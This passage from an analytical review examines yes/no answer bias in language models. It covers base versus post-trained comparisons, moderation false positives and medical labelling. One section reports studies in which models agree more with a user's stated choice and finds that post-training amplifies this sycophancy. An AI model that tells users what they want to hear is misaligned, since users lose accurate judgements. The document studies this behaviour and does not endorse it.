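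Retraining moved the cut-off between yes and no but barely changed how well the models told right answers from wrong ones. On general knowledge, where they did this fairly well, the cut-off moved closer to the midpoint and accuracy rose. On school maths, a bias towards no became a bias towards yes. Yu and colleagues cite higher F1 scores as a sign of better judgement. Llama's F1 score on maths rose from 0.43 to 0.65, which is still below the 0.67 that a program would score on the same balanced set by always answering yes.

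Training only on yes answers might produce such a shift no matter which heads it changed. Yu and colleagues tested this by retraining randomly chosen heads, which generally gave lower F1 scores and made the attention scores of two models swing widely. The selected heads therefore seem to matter, but the experiment doesn't show that they are the main cause of the bias.

The attention score is also a poor way to compare models. On school maths, Gemma 1.1 7B had a higher score than Mistral (160 against 116), yet Gemma confirmed 84% of the correct answers. Even within one model, the link can be weak. After adjusting for confidence in "yes", Llama's attention score was no longer significantly related to its confidence in "no".

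A model can also wrongly answer no for different reasons. Yu and colleagues took the general-knowledge questions for which Llama had rejected the correct answer and asked it the same questions in open form. Llama answered 39% correctly and 40% incorrectly, and indicated that it could not answer the remaining 21%.

### Saying no when knowledge is missing

Song, Yu and Yoon (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models*, based their experiment on that distinction. They first tested what each model knew without asking for a yes or no, and offered "I don't know" or "Unanswerable" as a reply. They sorted the questions by whether the model had the right answer, a wrong answer or no answer. They then asked about the same facts both as yes/no questions and as choices between two written-out options.

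Their measure, Δ, is accuracy when the correct answer is no minus accuracy when it is yes. This is the probability benchmark's bias with the sign reversed, so under the same assumptions the yes-rate is ½ (1 − Δ). The table gives the yes-rates implied by the averages over seven datasets. An unbiased model would have a yes-rate of 50%.

| Model | Had the right answer | Had a wrong answer | Had no answer | Had no answer, two options |
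|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45% | 35% | 18% | 58% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 33% | 22% | 9% | 37% |
| Mistral 7B | 58% | 53% | 47% | 44% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 47% | 36% | 58% |

All four models said yes less often when they had no answer. For Llama, Qwen and GPT-4o, the yes/no format was largely responsible, since they chose the affirmative option much more often when both options were written out. Mistral had no clear bias on average. Across the 28 combinations of model and dataset where knowledge was missing, the published table shows fewer affirmative answers in the yes/no format in 23. (The paper's text gives 85.7%, which would be 24.)

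Part of this pattern is arithmetic, because a model that gets nearly everything right makes too few errors to show much bias. But Llama got roughly a quarter of the yes/no questions wrong even when it had the right answer, and those errors were fairly evenly divided between wrong yeses and wrong noes. When it had no answer, most of its errors were wrong noes.

Adding a passage with the relevant facts gives stronger evidence because the questions stay the same. On questions for which the model had no answer, the passage raised the yes-rate from 18% to 42% in Llama, from 9% to 29% in Qwen and from 36% to 43% in GPT-4o. Mistral stayed at 47%. This condition is also the closest to text classification, where the prompt contains the item to be judged. Qwen was still biased with the passage, so supplying the relevant facts doesn't always remove the bias.

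Offering "Unanswerable" as a third reply mostly reduced the number of noes. On questions that Qwen could not answer and whose correct answer was yes, it changed 94% of its noes to "Unanswerable" but only 30% of its yeses. For GPT-4o, the figures were 62% and 34%. Many of the original noes evidently reflected a lack of knowledge. But on questions it could answer, Qwen also changed 60% of its correct noes and 9% of its correct yeses to "Unanswerable".

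Song and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning usually makes the bias worse. In one example, GPT-4o correctly answered yes when asked whether a certain novel's author had attended the University of Toronto. When told to reason first, it named the right author, found "no widely available information" about his attendance and answered no.

The evidence for a general effect of reasoning is mixed. Their bias score compares answers to yes/no questions with answers to two-option questions, so it can rise because the two-option answers have changed. When knowledge was missing, reasoning lowered the yes-rate itself from 47% to 33% in Mistral and from 36% to 29% in GPT-4o, but raised it from 18% to 23% in Llama and from 9% to 10% in Qwen. These models reasoned only because they were prompted to. Dong and colleagues found that reasoning reduced the lean towards no in several newer Qwen models.

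The attention score does not explain the effect of missing knowledge in every model. Llama's bias towards no was much stronger on questions it had no answer to than on those it had the right answer to, but its average attention score was slightly lower (5.71 compared with 5.88). One possible explanation is that attention to "No" adds a roughly constant push towards that answer, which changes the model's response only when the evidence is weak.

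### Could missing knowledge also produce too many yes answers?

If a model has a default answer that it gives whenever the evidence is weak, a default of yes will likewise produce too many yes answers when the model lacks the relevant knowledge. Dentella and colleagues suggested such a default as one explanation for their results, though they called it speculation.

Song and colleagues' results give it some support. On PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions, three of the four models leaned towards yes when they had no answer. The implied yes-rates were 82% for Mistral, 62% for Llama, 61% for GPT-4o and 13% for Qwen. Llama and GPT-4o leaned towards no on all six other datasets, so their default cannot be a fixed preference for one word. The samples were small, with only 100 questions for Llama, but Mistral's lean is too large to be due to chance. The result also fits the yes bias on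 the Swedish medical benchmark, which used translated PubMedQA questions without the abstracts.

A model that doesn't know the answer may instead be guessing the usual answer to that kind of question. Researchers often ask whether a treatment has an effect when they have found one, and yes is the most common answer in PubMedQA. Similarly, Dentella and colleagues' other suggestion was that a model might accept most sentences because correct ones vastly outnumber incorrect ones in the training text. None of these studies tested this explanation by changing how common each answer was in training.

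One of their own results is evidence against a simple default to yes. The models accepted only about half of the correct centre-embedded sentences, which are among the hardest to parse. A model that answered yes whenever it was unsure should have accepted most of them. However, the models may not have been unsure, because they may have treated the unusual word order as clear evidence of an error.

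Sorting the questions by knowledge also has a weakness, because it relies on the model's own replies, and the model may be biased toward or against writing "I don't know". The questions in the no-answer group are probably also more obscure than the others, and may differ from them in other ways.

Applying the explanation to content moderation requires a further assumption. A model that labels a post as hateful is usually given the whole post, so it more often lacks context or a clear definition than a fact. A similar default might apply to borderline posts, but none of these experiments tested that. They also examined finished models, so they cannot show whether a default came from pretraining or post-training. Determining that requires comparing the same model's answers and, where possible, its internal states before and after post-training.

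## Comparisons of models before and after post-training

An answer bias in an instruction-tuned model could come from pretraining, post-training or both. Developers of open models often publish the base model with the finished one, and a few also publish a copy from each stage in between. Researchers can ask every version the same question and see when a bias appears.

The literature suggests three main causes, each of which would leave different evidence:

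- **Word frequencies in pretraining.** A base model learns how often each word occurs, so it may favour the more common answer word. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* traces this idea to Zhao and colleagues (2021), who measured a model's preference by giving it an input without content. If this is the cause, the base model should already have the bias, and replacing an answer word with a rarer synonym should weaken it.
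- **Lopsided fine-tuning data.** The example dialogues may contain many more yeses than noes, or the reverse. The bias should then appear or grow during supervised fine-tuning. Two copies of a model that train on the same questions with different shares of yes answers should end up with different yes-rates.
- **Preference training that rewards agreement.** The people or models that compare replies may prefer the ones that agree with the user. The bias should then grow during preference training and depend on whether the prompt reveals the user's opinion.

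### An early comparison

In *Instructed to Bias*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023) argued that tuning creates or strengthens biases known from human psychology. They compared base models from the GPT-3, T5 and Mistral families with their tuned versions. In one test, the models judged whether arguments were logically valid. Some arguments were about invented things ("All zint are thade") and others about real things such as diamonds. The score was how much accuracy rose when common sense also pointed to the correct answer. It was between −0.03 and 0.05 for the base models and between 0.19 and 0.65 for the tuned ones.

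The tuned models clearly relied more on what sounded plausible. But the base models' low scores don't show that they were free of answer bias. The score compares a model's answers on two sets of arguments, so a base model that answered "valid" every time would also score zero. Itzhak and colleagues also read the base models' answers from probabilities and the tuned models' answers from generated text, which may account for some of the difference.

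### Biases in base models

Laubrock compared six base models of 4 to 12 billion parameters with their post-trained versions. The models classified German texts as written by a person ("Mensch") or an AI ("KI"), and English statements as "True" or "False", so the results concern answer bias in general and not the word "yes".

Some base models were extremely biased. The base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus answered "False" to almost every statement in a set of negations, although half were true, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China". Their criteria were +2.6 and +3.0, with "True" as the positive answer. On short chat messages, the OLMo 2 base model chose "KI" for 89% of the texts when the prompt listed the two answers in one order and for 0% in the other. Word frequency can't explain that difference, because it is the same in both orders.

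The paper reports how far the criterion moved when the order changed, averaged over the three kinds of German text.

| Model | Change in c, base | Change in c, post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 3.11 | 0.16 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.27 | 0.26 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 1.09 | 0.08 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.54 | 0.06 |

The order mattered less after post-training in all six models. This is not necessarily an improvement, because many of the models gave the same answer to nearly every text both before and after post-training, and the criterion of such a model can hardly move.

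Other comparisons also suggest that models have answer bias before post-training. *RBCorr* found more evenly distributed answers in instruction-tuned models than in base models, as Reif and Schwartz did with one of their two measures. Instruction tuning alone also does not determine the direction of a bias. In *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026), two instruction-tuned models judged the same 999 claims. Mistral 7B accepted 88% of them, including about 81% of the false ones, while Qwen 2.5 14B accepted 25%.

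### What post-training did to discrimination

Laubrock also tested whether the models had the information they needed by training linear probes, which are simple classifiers, on their internal states. The probes separated human from AI texts well, with a median d' of 1.35 for chat messages, 2.66 for newspaper articles and 3.70 for textbook summaries. A classifier that used only word frequencies did at least as well, so the clues were easy to find, but the models mostly failed to use them in their answers.

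The table gives d' for answers to the same prompts before and after post-training. For the negated statements, 4.54 is the highest d' the test could measure.

| Model | Textbook summaries, human or AI | Negated statements, true or false |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.01 → −0.49 | 0.06 → 3.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.64 → 0.68 | 1.97 → 4.54 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.55 → −0.02 | 4.54 → 4.54 |
| OLMo 2 7B | −0.12 → −0.44 | 0.80 → 3.10 |
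| Apertus 1.5 8B | 0.43 → −0.04 | −0.88 → 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 0.01 → 0.39 | 4.54 → 3.80 |

Across the three kinds of German text, d' fell in 14 of 18 comparisons, with a mean change of −0.34 (95% interval −0.56 to −0.11). Averaged over three wordings of the prompt, the change was −0.29, but d' fell with every wording in only 8 of the 18 comparisons. Post-training therefore made these judgments worse on average, though the average is a weak guide to how any one model changed.

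A negative d' means that the model gave human texts higher "KI" scores than AI texts, which no cut-off can correct. On the chat messages, most of the post-trained models gave higher "KI" scores to texts with long words, adjectives and low readability. The AI messages, written by models instructed to sound like a private group chat, had fewer of these features than the students' messages. Laubrock suggests that the post-trained models' scores may reflect an outdated stereotype of AI writing, but could not test this directly.

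Post-training had the opposite effect on the negated statements. Probes separated true from false statements almost perfectly in every model, both before and after post-training. Four of the six base models nevertheless answered poorly, and post-training corrected this in all four. The results for the Gemma 3 models are less certain because the base versions seldom gave either answer word.

The intermediate versions show that the changes happened mostly during supervised fine-tuning. On the textbook summaries, OLMo 2's d' fell from −0.12 to −0.50 at this stage and hardly changed afterwards, while Apertus's d' fell from 0.43 to −0.04. Supervised fine-tuning also corrected both models' answers on the negated statements. Preference training added little in either case.

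To locate the change within the model, Laubrock copied internal states from one version of a model into the other. Halfway through Apertus, replacing the base model's states for the text left d' at 0.43, while replacing its states for the question and answer cue after the text lowered d' to −0.42. By that depth, post-training had changed how the model used the text to answer the question, and its representation of the text no longer made a difference. The results for earlier layers were less clear-cut. In OLMo 2, the tuned model's states for the negated statements could alone account for up to 82% of the repair.

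A third task, which gave weaker results, came closest to the ordinary yes bias. The models judged whether hotel reviews were truthful or deceptive, and half were deceptive. All the post-trained models answered "Truthful" 83% to 92% of the time. The base models had mostly judged by tone, treating positive reviews as more truthful than negative ones. Post-training weakened that tendency in most models, but none became good at telling truthful reviews from deceptive ones (d' was at most 0.86).

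### Telling the model the base rate

Many of the texts that people classify have a known or estimated base rate, and a prompt can include it. Laubrock tested how models use this information by adding a sentence that put the share of AI texts at 20% or 80%. If a model treats its answer probabilities as real probabilities, the higher figure should raise the log-odds of "KI" for every text by the same amount:

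ln(0.8/0.2) − ln(0.2/0.8) = ln 16 ≈ 2.77

The base models moved by 0.18 to 1.40 in log-odds. Five of the six post-trained models moved by 3.67 to 10.93, and OLMo 3 Think moved by 1.21. For a text that could equally well be human or AI, a model that used the sentence correctly would give a probability of 20% in one case and 80% in the other. A shift of 10.93, centred on even odds, would move the probability from about 0.4% to 99.6%. The smallest shift among the base models would move it from about 48% to 52%.

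Part of this over-reaction arises because post-trained models give more extreme probabilities in general, since their log-odds also varied more from text to text. Relative to that variation, the stated base rate had more effect after post-training in five of the six models, though this did not always hold with a second wording of the prompt. Wording also changed the size of the shift, which nearly halved in the post-trained Gemma 3 4B when the prompt gave the share of human texts first. Stating the base rate in a prompt is therefore an unreliable way to set a classifier's cut-off.

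### Changing the training examples

Comparisons of finished models can't show which part of the training caused a change. Laubrock therefore trained copies of the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 of the model's usual example conversations, plus 1,994 judgments of German news articles. One group got correct human-or-AI labels, another got random labels, and a third answered "Ja" or "Nein" (yes or no) to questions about the articles' topics. Laubrock trained each version three times, and the table shows the average d' on human-or-AI judgments.

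| Test texts | Correct labels | Random labels | Topic questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| News similar to the training texts | 4.28 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Local newspaper articles | 2.18 | −0.06 | −0.19 |
| Textbook summaries | 1.39 | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| Chat messages | −0.58 | −0.21 | 0.04 |

Training on correct labels greatly improved the models' answers on articles and textbook summaries but made them worse than chance on chat messages. The features that distinguish AI-written news from human-written news suggest the wrong answer in the chats. After this training, the models' answers on the chats had a correlation of 0.68 with a probe that Laubrock had trained on news in the original base model. The added examples had taught the models to use information they already had, even where it was misleading.

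This is causal evidence that a small number of examples can determine which texts get higher scores for an answer. It doesn't test the effect of lopsided data, because no group got a deliberately larger share of one answer. With random labels, the criterion still ranged from −1.10 to +2.33 across training runs, so a strong lean can evidently arise from training that contains no useful signal. Training on yes/no questions about topics didn't remove the lean on the authorship question, as those models never answered "KI".

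Real training data fit the same explanation. OLMo 2's 939,344 fine-tuning conversations include 2,685 requests to judge whether something is true or false, but Laubrock found none to judge whether an AI wrote a text. Post-training improved the model's true/false judgments and harmed its judgments of AI authorship. This is only a correlation, however, and training on the 20,000 ordinary conversations alone did not reproduce the harm.

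Yu and colleagues tested the effect of one-sided answers more directly. They retrained only selected attention heads, using only yes answers, and a bias towards no on school maths became a bias towards yes. One-sided examples can therefore produce a yes bias, at least when training is limited to selected heads. The result does not show whether ordinary fine-tuning data are one-sided enough to do the same.

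### Preference training against excess yes answers

Models that answer questions about images have long tended to answer yes too often. Wadhawan, Harel-Canada and colleagues (2025), in *VAPR*, attribute this partly to the data used to fine-tune one such model, LLaVA, which contain mostly affirmative examples. From those data they built 30,000 preference pairs, each with a correct reply and a wrong one of similar length and style. For example, the correct reply might be that a picture shows four planes, and the wrong one that it shows six. Yes and no were each the correct answer to half of the yes/no questions.

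They trained six models from three families with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the better reply more probable relative to the worse one. For each pair, it tries to raise this difference above its starting value:

Δ = log P(better reply) − log P(worse reply)

If the better reply begins with "Yes" and the worse one with "No", Δ includes the log-odds of yes against no. Training on a set in which the better reply was always "Yes" would raise those log-odds on every question. In a balanced set, the increases and decreases should roughly cancel, so the model would learn from the differences between the questions.

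Before preference training, the models answered "yes" too often on NaturalBench, a set of deliberately difficult questions about pairs of images. Afterwards, they gave fewer incorrect "yes" answers, and many began to answer "no" more often than "yes". The shift was strongest in the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA. Preference training can therefore reduce a bias toward "yes", and can even replace it with a bias toward "no".

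Wadhawan and colleagues attribute the shift in bias to the models' better understanding of images. Accuracy did rise, but if yes and no were correct equally often in the test, better understanding alone should not have moved the answers past an even split. Their experiment also changed several things at once, including the balance of yes and no, the similarity of the paired replies and the training method, so it shows that the whole procedure moved the bias but not which part did. The result may not carry over to models that classify text.

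### Agreeing with the user

A model may agree with a user who thinks a post is hateful because it always answers yes or because it always sides with the user. A model that always answers yes would do so even if the user had no opinion. One that always sides with the user may have no preference for "yes", and will answer no if the user writes "I don't think this post is hateful. Is it?" Telling these habits apart requires asking the same question with and without the user's opinion.

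*This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (Parikh, 2026) tested 106 models on 20 everyday decisions, such as whether to name a cat Luna or Willow. The neutral question was "Is Luna the better choice?" Other versions turned it into a statement ending in "right?" or "maybe?", or added "I've settled on Luna" before the question. Each model also got the same questions about Willow, so a preference for one name could not affect the average. The paper measures agreement as the yes-rate when the user expresses a view minus the yes-rate for the neutral question. A constant tendency to say yes raises both rates equally and cancels out, unless a rate is close to 0% or 100%.

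On the neutral questions, the models answered yes 48% of the time on average, but GPT-3.5 Turbo did so 91% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 1%. Only one of two names can be the better choice, so consistent answers give a yes-rate of at most 50%. Some of the noes may be refusals to choose, since the models could reply only yes or no.

How often a model said yes to neutral questions was almost unrelated to how it reacted when the user ended a statement with "right?". GPT-5.6-Luna answered yes to 48% of neutral questions, but it did so only 20% of the time when the user ended with "right?" and 96% of the time when the user had already settled on the option. Neither a single tendency to agree nor a fixed preference for yes can describe this pattern.

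Parikh then tested four open models at different stages of training. The table gives the rise in yes answers, in percentage points, when the user had settled on an option.

| Model | Base | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | +19 | +19 | +42 | +36 |
| OLMo 3 7B | −1 | +13 | +18 | +18 |
| Tulu 3 8B | +2 | +20 | +24 | +24 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | +17 | no version tested | no version tested | +31 (final model) |

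Post-training increased agreement in all four models. In OLMo 3 7B and Tulu 3, most of the increase came during supervised fine-tuning, before preference training. The largest increase came with preference training only in OLMo 3.1 32B, though this should be the general pattern if rewards for agreement were the main cause.

However, that earlier increase is harder to interpret because the base models got the question as plain text, while the tuned models got it as a message from a user. The Tulu base model also gave a plain yes or no in only 51% of its replies, and all other replies counted as not agreeing, which left less room for an effect. Comparisons between supervised fine-tuning and preference training don't have this difference in format.

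Two of the base models already agreed more when the user had chosen an option, so post-training isn't the only source of agreement. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) found something similar inside Llama 3.1 8B. The ten early attention heads that contributed most to agreement in the instruction-tuned model had an average effect of 0.116 in that model and 0.051 in the base model, so tuning seems to have strengthened an existing mechanism.

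Post-training can also reduce some forms of agreement. According to *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Tjuatja and colleagues (2024) found that reinforcement learning from human feedback made models less sensitive to wording that biases people's survey answers. In five of the six commercial families that Parikh followed over time, newer models agreed less when a user added "right?", while older ones tended to agree more. None of the four open models agreed less in response to "right?" at any stage. Yet 105 of the 106 models agreed more when the user had settled on an option, by 24 points on average.

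These results for each training stage are differences between two prompts, so they don't show whether post-training raised the yes-rate for neutral questions, which make up most classification prompts. A model's tendency to agree should matter more when the prompt reveals an expected answer, for example when it includes a statement that a moderator already considers the post hateful.

### Which causes have experimental support

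The best-supported cause is the content of the training examples. Yu and colleagues moved the cut-off by training only on yes answers, and Laubrock changed which texts scored higher by adding labelled judgments. Neither experiment varied the share of yes answers in an otherwise ordinary fine-tuning set, so it is plausible but still conjecture that unbalanced data cause the biases of widely used models.

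Pretraining can leave a model with a strong answer bias, as the OLMo 2 and Apertus base models show. Whether word frequency contributes to this bias is much less certain, because none of these studies varied how often the answer words appeared in the training text. Base models may also have learned which answer usually follows a certain kind of question, or which of two listed options people tend to repeat.

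The image experiment shows that preference training on a suitable set of pairs can reduce excess yes answers. No experiment here changed only the reward for agreement and then measured answers to neutral questions. Such a reward might not raise the yes-rate on neutral questions, since the tag-question results show that the same model can agree readily with a user's stated choice and still answer no to most neutral questions.

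## Comparisons with human labels in content moderation and medicine

Researchers who test models on real posts and medical records usually compare the model's labels with human labels. A "false positive" then means that the model gave the positive label where the human labeler, or a majority of labelers, did not.

### Opposite errors on the same tweets

In *Two Wrongs, No Right*, Kotte (2026) audited three instruction-tuned 7B models on six tasks from TweetEval, a public collection of labelled tweets, with four versions of the prompt. The hate-speech task had 500 tweets and the offensive-language task had 860. People had labelled 43.0% of the tweets in the hate-speech task as hateful. The prompt asked for one of two labels, such as "non-hate" or "hate speech", rather than a yes or no. The table shows the results for the neutral prompt, with d' and c calculated from the published error rates.

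| Task | Model | Harmful tweets caught | Harmless tweets flagged | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | Zephyr | 68.4% | 23.9% | 1.19 | +0.12 |
| Hate speech | Mistral | 94.9% | 60.4% | 1.37 | −0.95 |
| Hate speech | Qwen 2.5 | 93.5% | 53.3% | 1.43 | −0.80 |
| Offensive language | Zephyr | 27.1% | 3.1% | 1.26 | +1.24 |
| Offensive language | Mistral | 68.8% | 16.5% | 1.46 | +0.24 |
| Offensive language | Qwen 2.5 | 73.7% | 18.1% | 1.55 | +0.14 |

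Zephyr missed 72.9% of the offensive tweets, while Mistral flagged 60.4% of the harmless tweets as hate speech. Mistral's error rates on hate speech nearly match those of the hypothetical Model A. The models differ little in d', so most of the contrast comes from their different cut-offs.

Kotte calls Zephyr's pattern leniency and Mistral's and Qwen's overcorrection, and treats both as forms of social-desirability bias, survey researchers' term for giving answers that look good rather than accurate ones. But overcorrection describes Mistral and Qwen only on hate speech. On offensive language, both missed a larger share of harmful tweets than the share of harmless tweets they wrongly flagged. The prompts for both tasks listed the harmless label first, so a fixed preference for the first or last option can't explain why Mistral's criterion moved from −0.95 on hate speech to +0.24 on offensive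 language.

Zephyr's developers built it from an earlier release of the Mistral 7B base model, so post-training may explain much of its difference from Mistral's own instruction-tuned version. The audit can't isolate the effect of post-training because the models differ in several ways.

Zephyr labeled 43.0% of the tweets as hate speech, which matched the true share exactly, but only because its errors cancelled out in the total. It missed 68 of the 215 hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 68 of the 285 harmless ones, so almost a third of the tweets it flagged were harmless. The match would disappear at a different base rate. If 5% of the tweets were hateful, Zephyr would flag 26% at the same error rates. Mistral and Qwen overestimated the share in the test set, at 75.2% and 70.6%.

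None of the other prompts fixed this. One described the model as committed to safety and fairness, one described it as a deterministic labelling function, and one asked for brief reasoning first. Mistral's estimated share of hate speech fell to between 65.0% and 70.0%, and Qwen's to about 68%, both still far too high. Asking for reasoning reduced Zephyr's misses from 31.6% to 20.2%. The published figures imply that its false alarms also fell slightly, so Zephyr got better at telling hate speech from other tweets and didn't just shift its cut-off. Reasoning slightly increased misses in the other two models. Kotte gives no confidence intervals, but a false positive rate measured on 285 tweets has a margin of error of about six points either way, so the smaller differences between prompts may be due to chance.

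On a task with three labels, the models instead labelled too many tweets as taking no position on abortion. According to the human labels, 67.5% of the 280 tweets opposed abortion, but Zephyr labelled only 27.9% that way and the other two models 43.9%. Mistral's figure ranged from 37.1% to 53.9% depending on the prompt. A model that overuses an accusing label on one task can therefore underuse a strong label on another.

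### Texts that mention a group or a sensitive topic

Language models were already known to over-flag hate speech. In *Don't Go To Extremes*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2024) tested Llama 2 7B, Mixtral 8x7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo on implicit hate speech, which conveys hostility without slurs. They used 1,200 statements from each of two datasets, Latent Hatred and SBIC, and 260 from a third, ToxiGen, with half of each set hateful. The prompts included six labelled examples, so the classification was few-shot.

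On the Latent Hatred dataset, the published precision and recall imply that Mixtral wrongly flagged about 61% of the harmless statements when it had to answer yes or no, Llama about 46% and GPT-3.5 about 20%. When the models had to choose between "hateful" and "neutral" instead, the rates rose to 99%, 63% and 25%, so a preference for the word "yes" can't be the main reason for the false flags.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the false positives to the content of the harmless statements. Many of these statements in Latent Hatred and SBIC mention a minority or a sensitive subject without hostility. One is a news headline about vandals targeting the home of black women. The harmless statements in ToxiGen are milder, and Llama wrongly flagged only about 5% of them when asked the same yes/no question.

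This pattern could come from an overly broad concept of hate or from a general lean towards answering "hateful". Such a lean mainly changes answers on items near the cut-off, and a headline about an attack on black women is closer to the cut-off than a remark about confiding in a friend. The answer format also had erratic effects. When the options were "A: Yes" and "B: No", Mixtral flagged every statement in SBIC, but in ToxiGen it flagged only 16% of the hateful statements and none of the harmless ones.

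A cleaner test changes only the group a sentence mentions. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) did this with four newer models and HateCheck, a set of 3,728 test sentences built from templates. All four agreed well with the human labels overall, but Hy4 missed hateful sentences about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same sentences about other groups. The gap was 4.4 points for DeepSeek and 1.6 for GLM. A general preference for one answer would affect every version of a sentence alike, so these gaps must come from how the models treat the group mentioned. In these cases the models gave too few positive labels, though most combinations of group and model showed no clear gap.

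Models can also over-flag on just one subject. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of TikTok comments on immigration, language models flagged too many comments about border control as hateful. This topic accounted for only about 3% of all disagreements between the models and people. The test set contained about eleven such comments, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

### The model's concept and the task's definition

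People who ask a model to flag "toxic" posts may mean attacks on minorities, insults between players of a video game, or anything rude enough to drive someone out of a discussion. A model learns its own notion of toxicity in training, which may not match the one behind the human labels. In *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026) tested how much this mismatch matters with nine models and five main datasets, using 1,000 texts per model and dataset pair.

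To measure how closely each model's concept of toxicity matched a dataset's official definition, the researchers asked the model to explain in its own words what makes content toxic. They used six other programs to convert the explanation and the definition into numerical vectors, then averaged the similarity scores. Models whose explanation was closer to the definition tended to be more accurate on that dataset. The correlation was 0.41 (95% interval 0.15 to 0.62) over 54 pairs of model and dataset, after adjusting for differences between datasets. Measures of how well a model had memorised the texts showed no such relationship with accuracy. The correlation is moderate, and the study didn't test whether changing a model's concept of toxicity would change its accuracy.

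In *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, adding definitions and examples to the prompt corrected 34.8% of the errors the models had made when given only the task's name. (The conference abstract gave 36.4%, which the full paper revised.) This average includes runs with definitions borrowed from other datasets, but the official definition also corrected only about a third of the errors. It changed 11.3% of the labels and raised average accuracy from 80.3% to 82.0%. With two possible labels, every change either corrects an error or creates one, so about 6.5% of all labels were corrected and 4.8% became wrong.

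Errors models made with high confidence were the hardest to correct. Added instructions fixed 51.8% of errors with a stated confidence between 60% and 70%, but only 20.8% of those above 90%. Casanova and colleagues also tried three rounds of correction in one conversation, adding examples, then the definition, then a request to reconsider. This fixed 18.7% of a sample of errors.

However, hate-speech definitions that require an attack on a protected group lowered the share of positive labels by 7 to 12 percentage points, and broad definitions of toxicity raised it by 9 to 13 points. On comments from Fox News, average accuracy ranged from 61.6% with a definition meant for gaming chat to 78.4% with one meant for hate speech on Twitter. A short instruction can therefore change how many items a model flags without making it much better at choosing which items to flag.

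The models' average stated confidence stayed between 85% and 91% whichever definition they received, so it did not indicate when a definition was wrong. Zhang and colleagues found that the older models' confidence was similarly insensitive to difficulty. On Latent Hatred, Mixtral's probabilities for its chosen answers separated right answers from wrong ones poorly, with an AUROC of 0.645, although they looked well calibrated because they lay mostly between 0.5 and 0.7, close to its accuracy of 61%.

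In *Beyond Imperfect Alternatives with Rulemapping* (von Cossel, 2026), models judged whether posts amounted to incitement to hatred, which German criminal law defines unusually explicitly. With ordinary prompts, precision was only 0.34 to 0.49, partly because models confused offensive posts with illegal ones. The offence requires an attack, a protected target, and a likelihood of disturbing the public peace. A post calling for ethnic Germans to be wiped out meets the first two conditions but, on von Cossel's reading, not the third, because Germans are the majority in Germany.

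When the models judged each condition separately and a fixed rule combined the answers, precision rose to 0.80–0.86 and recall was 0.82–0.89. The clearer concept may explain the gain, but so may a stricter cut-off, since a positive label now required several yes answers. Von Cossel is affiliated with the company that develops the method.

### Medical abstracts and clinical notes

Medical questions are often more narrowly defined than questions about toxicity, yet yes-rates differ just as much. In *Benchmarking large language models for pathogen–disease classification in post-acute infection syndromes*, Khalid, Wölker and colleagues (2026) gave 19 open-weight models the titles and abstracts of 994 medical papers and asked whether each text reported a relationship between a named pathogen and a named disease. People had labelled about a third of the abstracts positive.

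The table shows five of the models with no examples in the prompt. The ranges in brackets are 95% intervals, and the last three columns are calculated from the published figures.

| Model | Recall | Specificity | Yes-rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.96 (0.95–0.99) | 0.56 (0.52–0.60) | 62% | 1.90 | −0.80 |
| Llama 3.1 Nemotron 70B | 0.91 (0.89–0.95) | 0.68 (0.63–0.71) | 52% | 1.81 | −0.44 |
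| Mistral Small | 0.82 (0.77–0.86) | 0.81 (0.77–0.84) | 40% | 1.79 | −0.02 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.79 (0.76–0.85) | 0.83 (0.80–0.86) | 38% | 1.76 | +0.07 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.66 (0.60–0.70) | 0.82 (0.79–0.85) | 34% | 1.33 | +0.25 |

Qwen 2.5 72B has higher balanced accuracy than Llama 3.1 70B (0.81 against 0.76), but their d' values are close, and Llama's is if anything higher. Llama found more of the real relationships than Qwen did, but it also reported many more that the annotators had not. Nemotron, which Nvidia made by training the same Llama model further with human feedback, has a similar d' but a stricter cut-off. This suggests that the extra training mainly changed how readily the model gave the positive label.

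Fourteen of the 19 models leaned towards the positive label, Mistral Small only barely. The models at the two extremes were useless as classifiers. A 7B DeepSeek model labelled almost every abstract positive, while PMC-LLaMA, trained on medical papers, found only 5% of the positives.

Adding three examples to the prompt made Llama 3.1 8B give more positive labels, which raised its recall from 0.66 to 0.94 but lowered its specificity from 0.82 to 0.20. Instructions to reason step by step also made most general-purpose models give more positive labels, and Llama 3.1 70B's specificity fell from 0.56 to 0.26. Some smaller reasoning models instead gave fewer positive labels and became more accurate. Khalid and colleagues did not control for the quality of the examples, so other examples might have had a different effect.

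In a larger study, *Labeling Clinical Notes With Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Nazmifar and colleagues (2026) asked 46 models yes/no questions about whether each of 380 patients had each of 29 conditions, according to the patient's clinical notes. The correct answer was yes for 15.1% of the 11,020 questions.

Llama 3.1 70B had a recall of 78.5% (76.5–80.5) and a precision of 65.1% (63.0–67.2). Qwen 2.5 72B had a recall of 58.4% (56.0–60.8) and a precision of 80.9% (78.6–83.1). These figures imply that Llama answered yes to about 18% of the questions and Qwen to about 11%. Their d' values are again almost equal, at 2.23 and 2.18. Llama was thus more inclined than Qwen to say yes on both medical tasks, although the tasks differed in answer format, texts and base rate. Two tasks are too few to call this a stable trait of the models, but the agreement is notable given the reversals between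 the artificial benchmarks.

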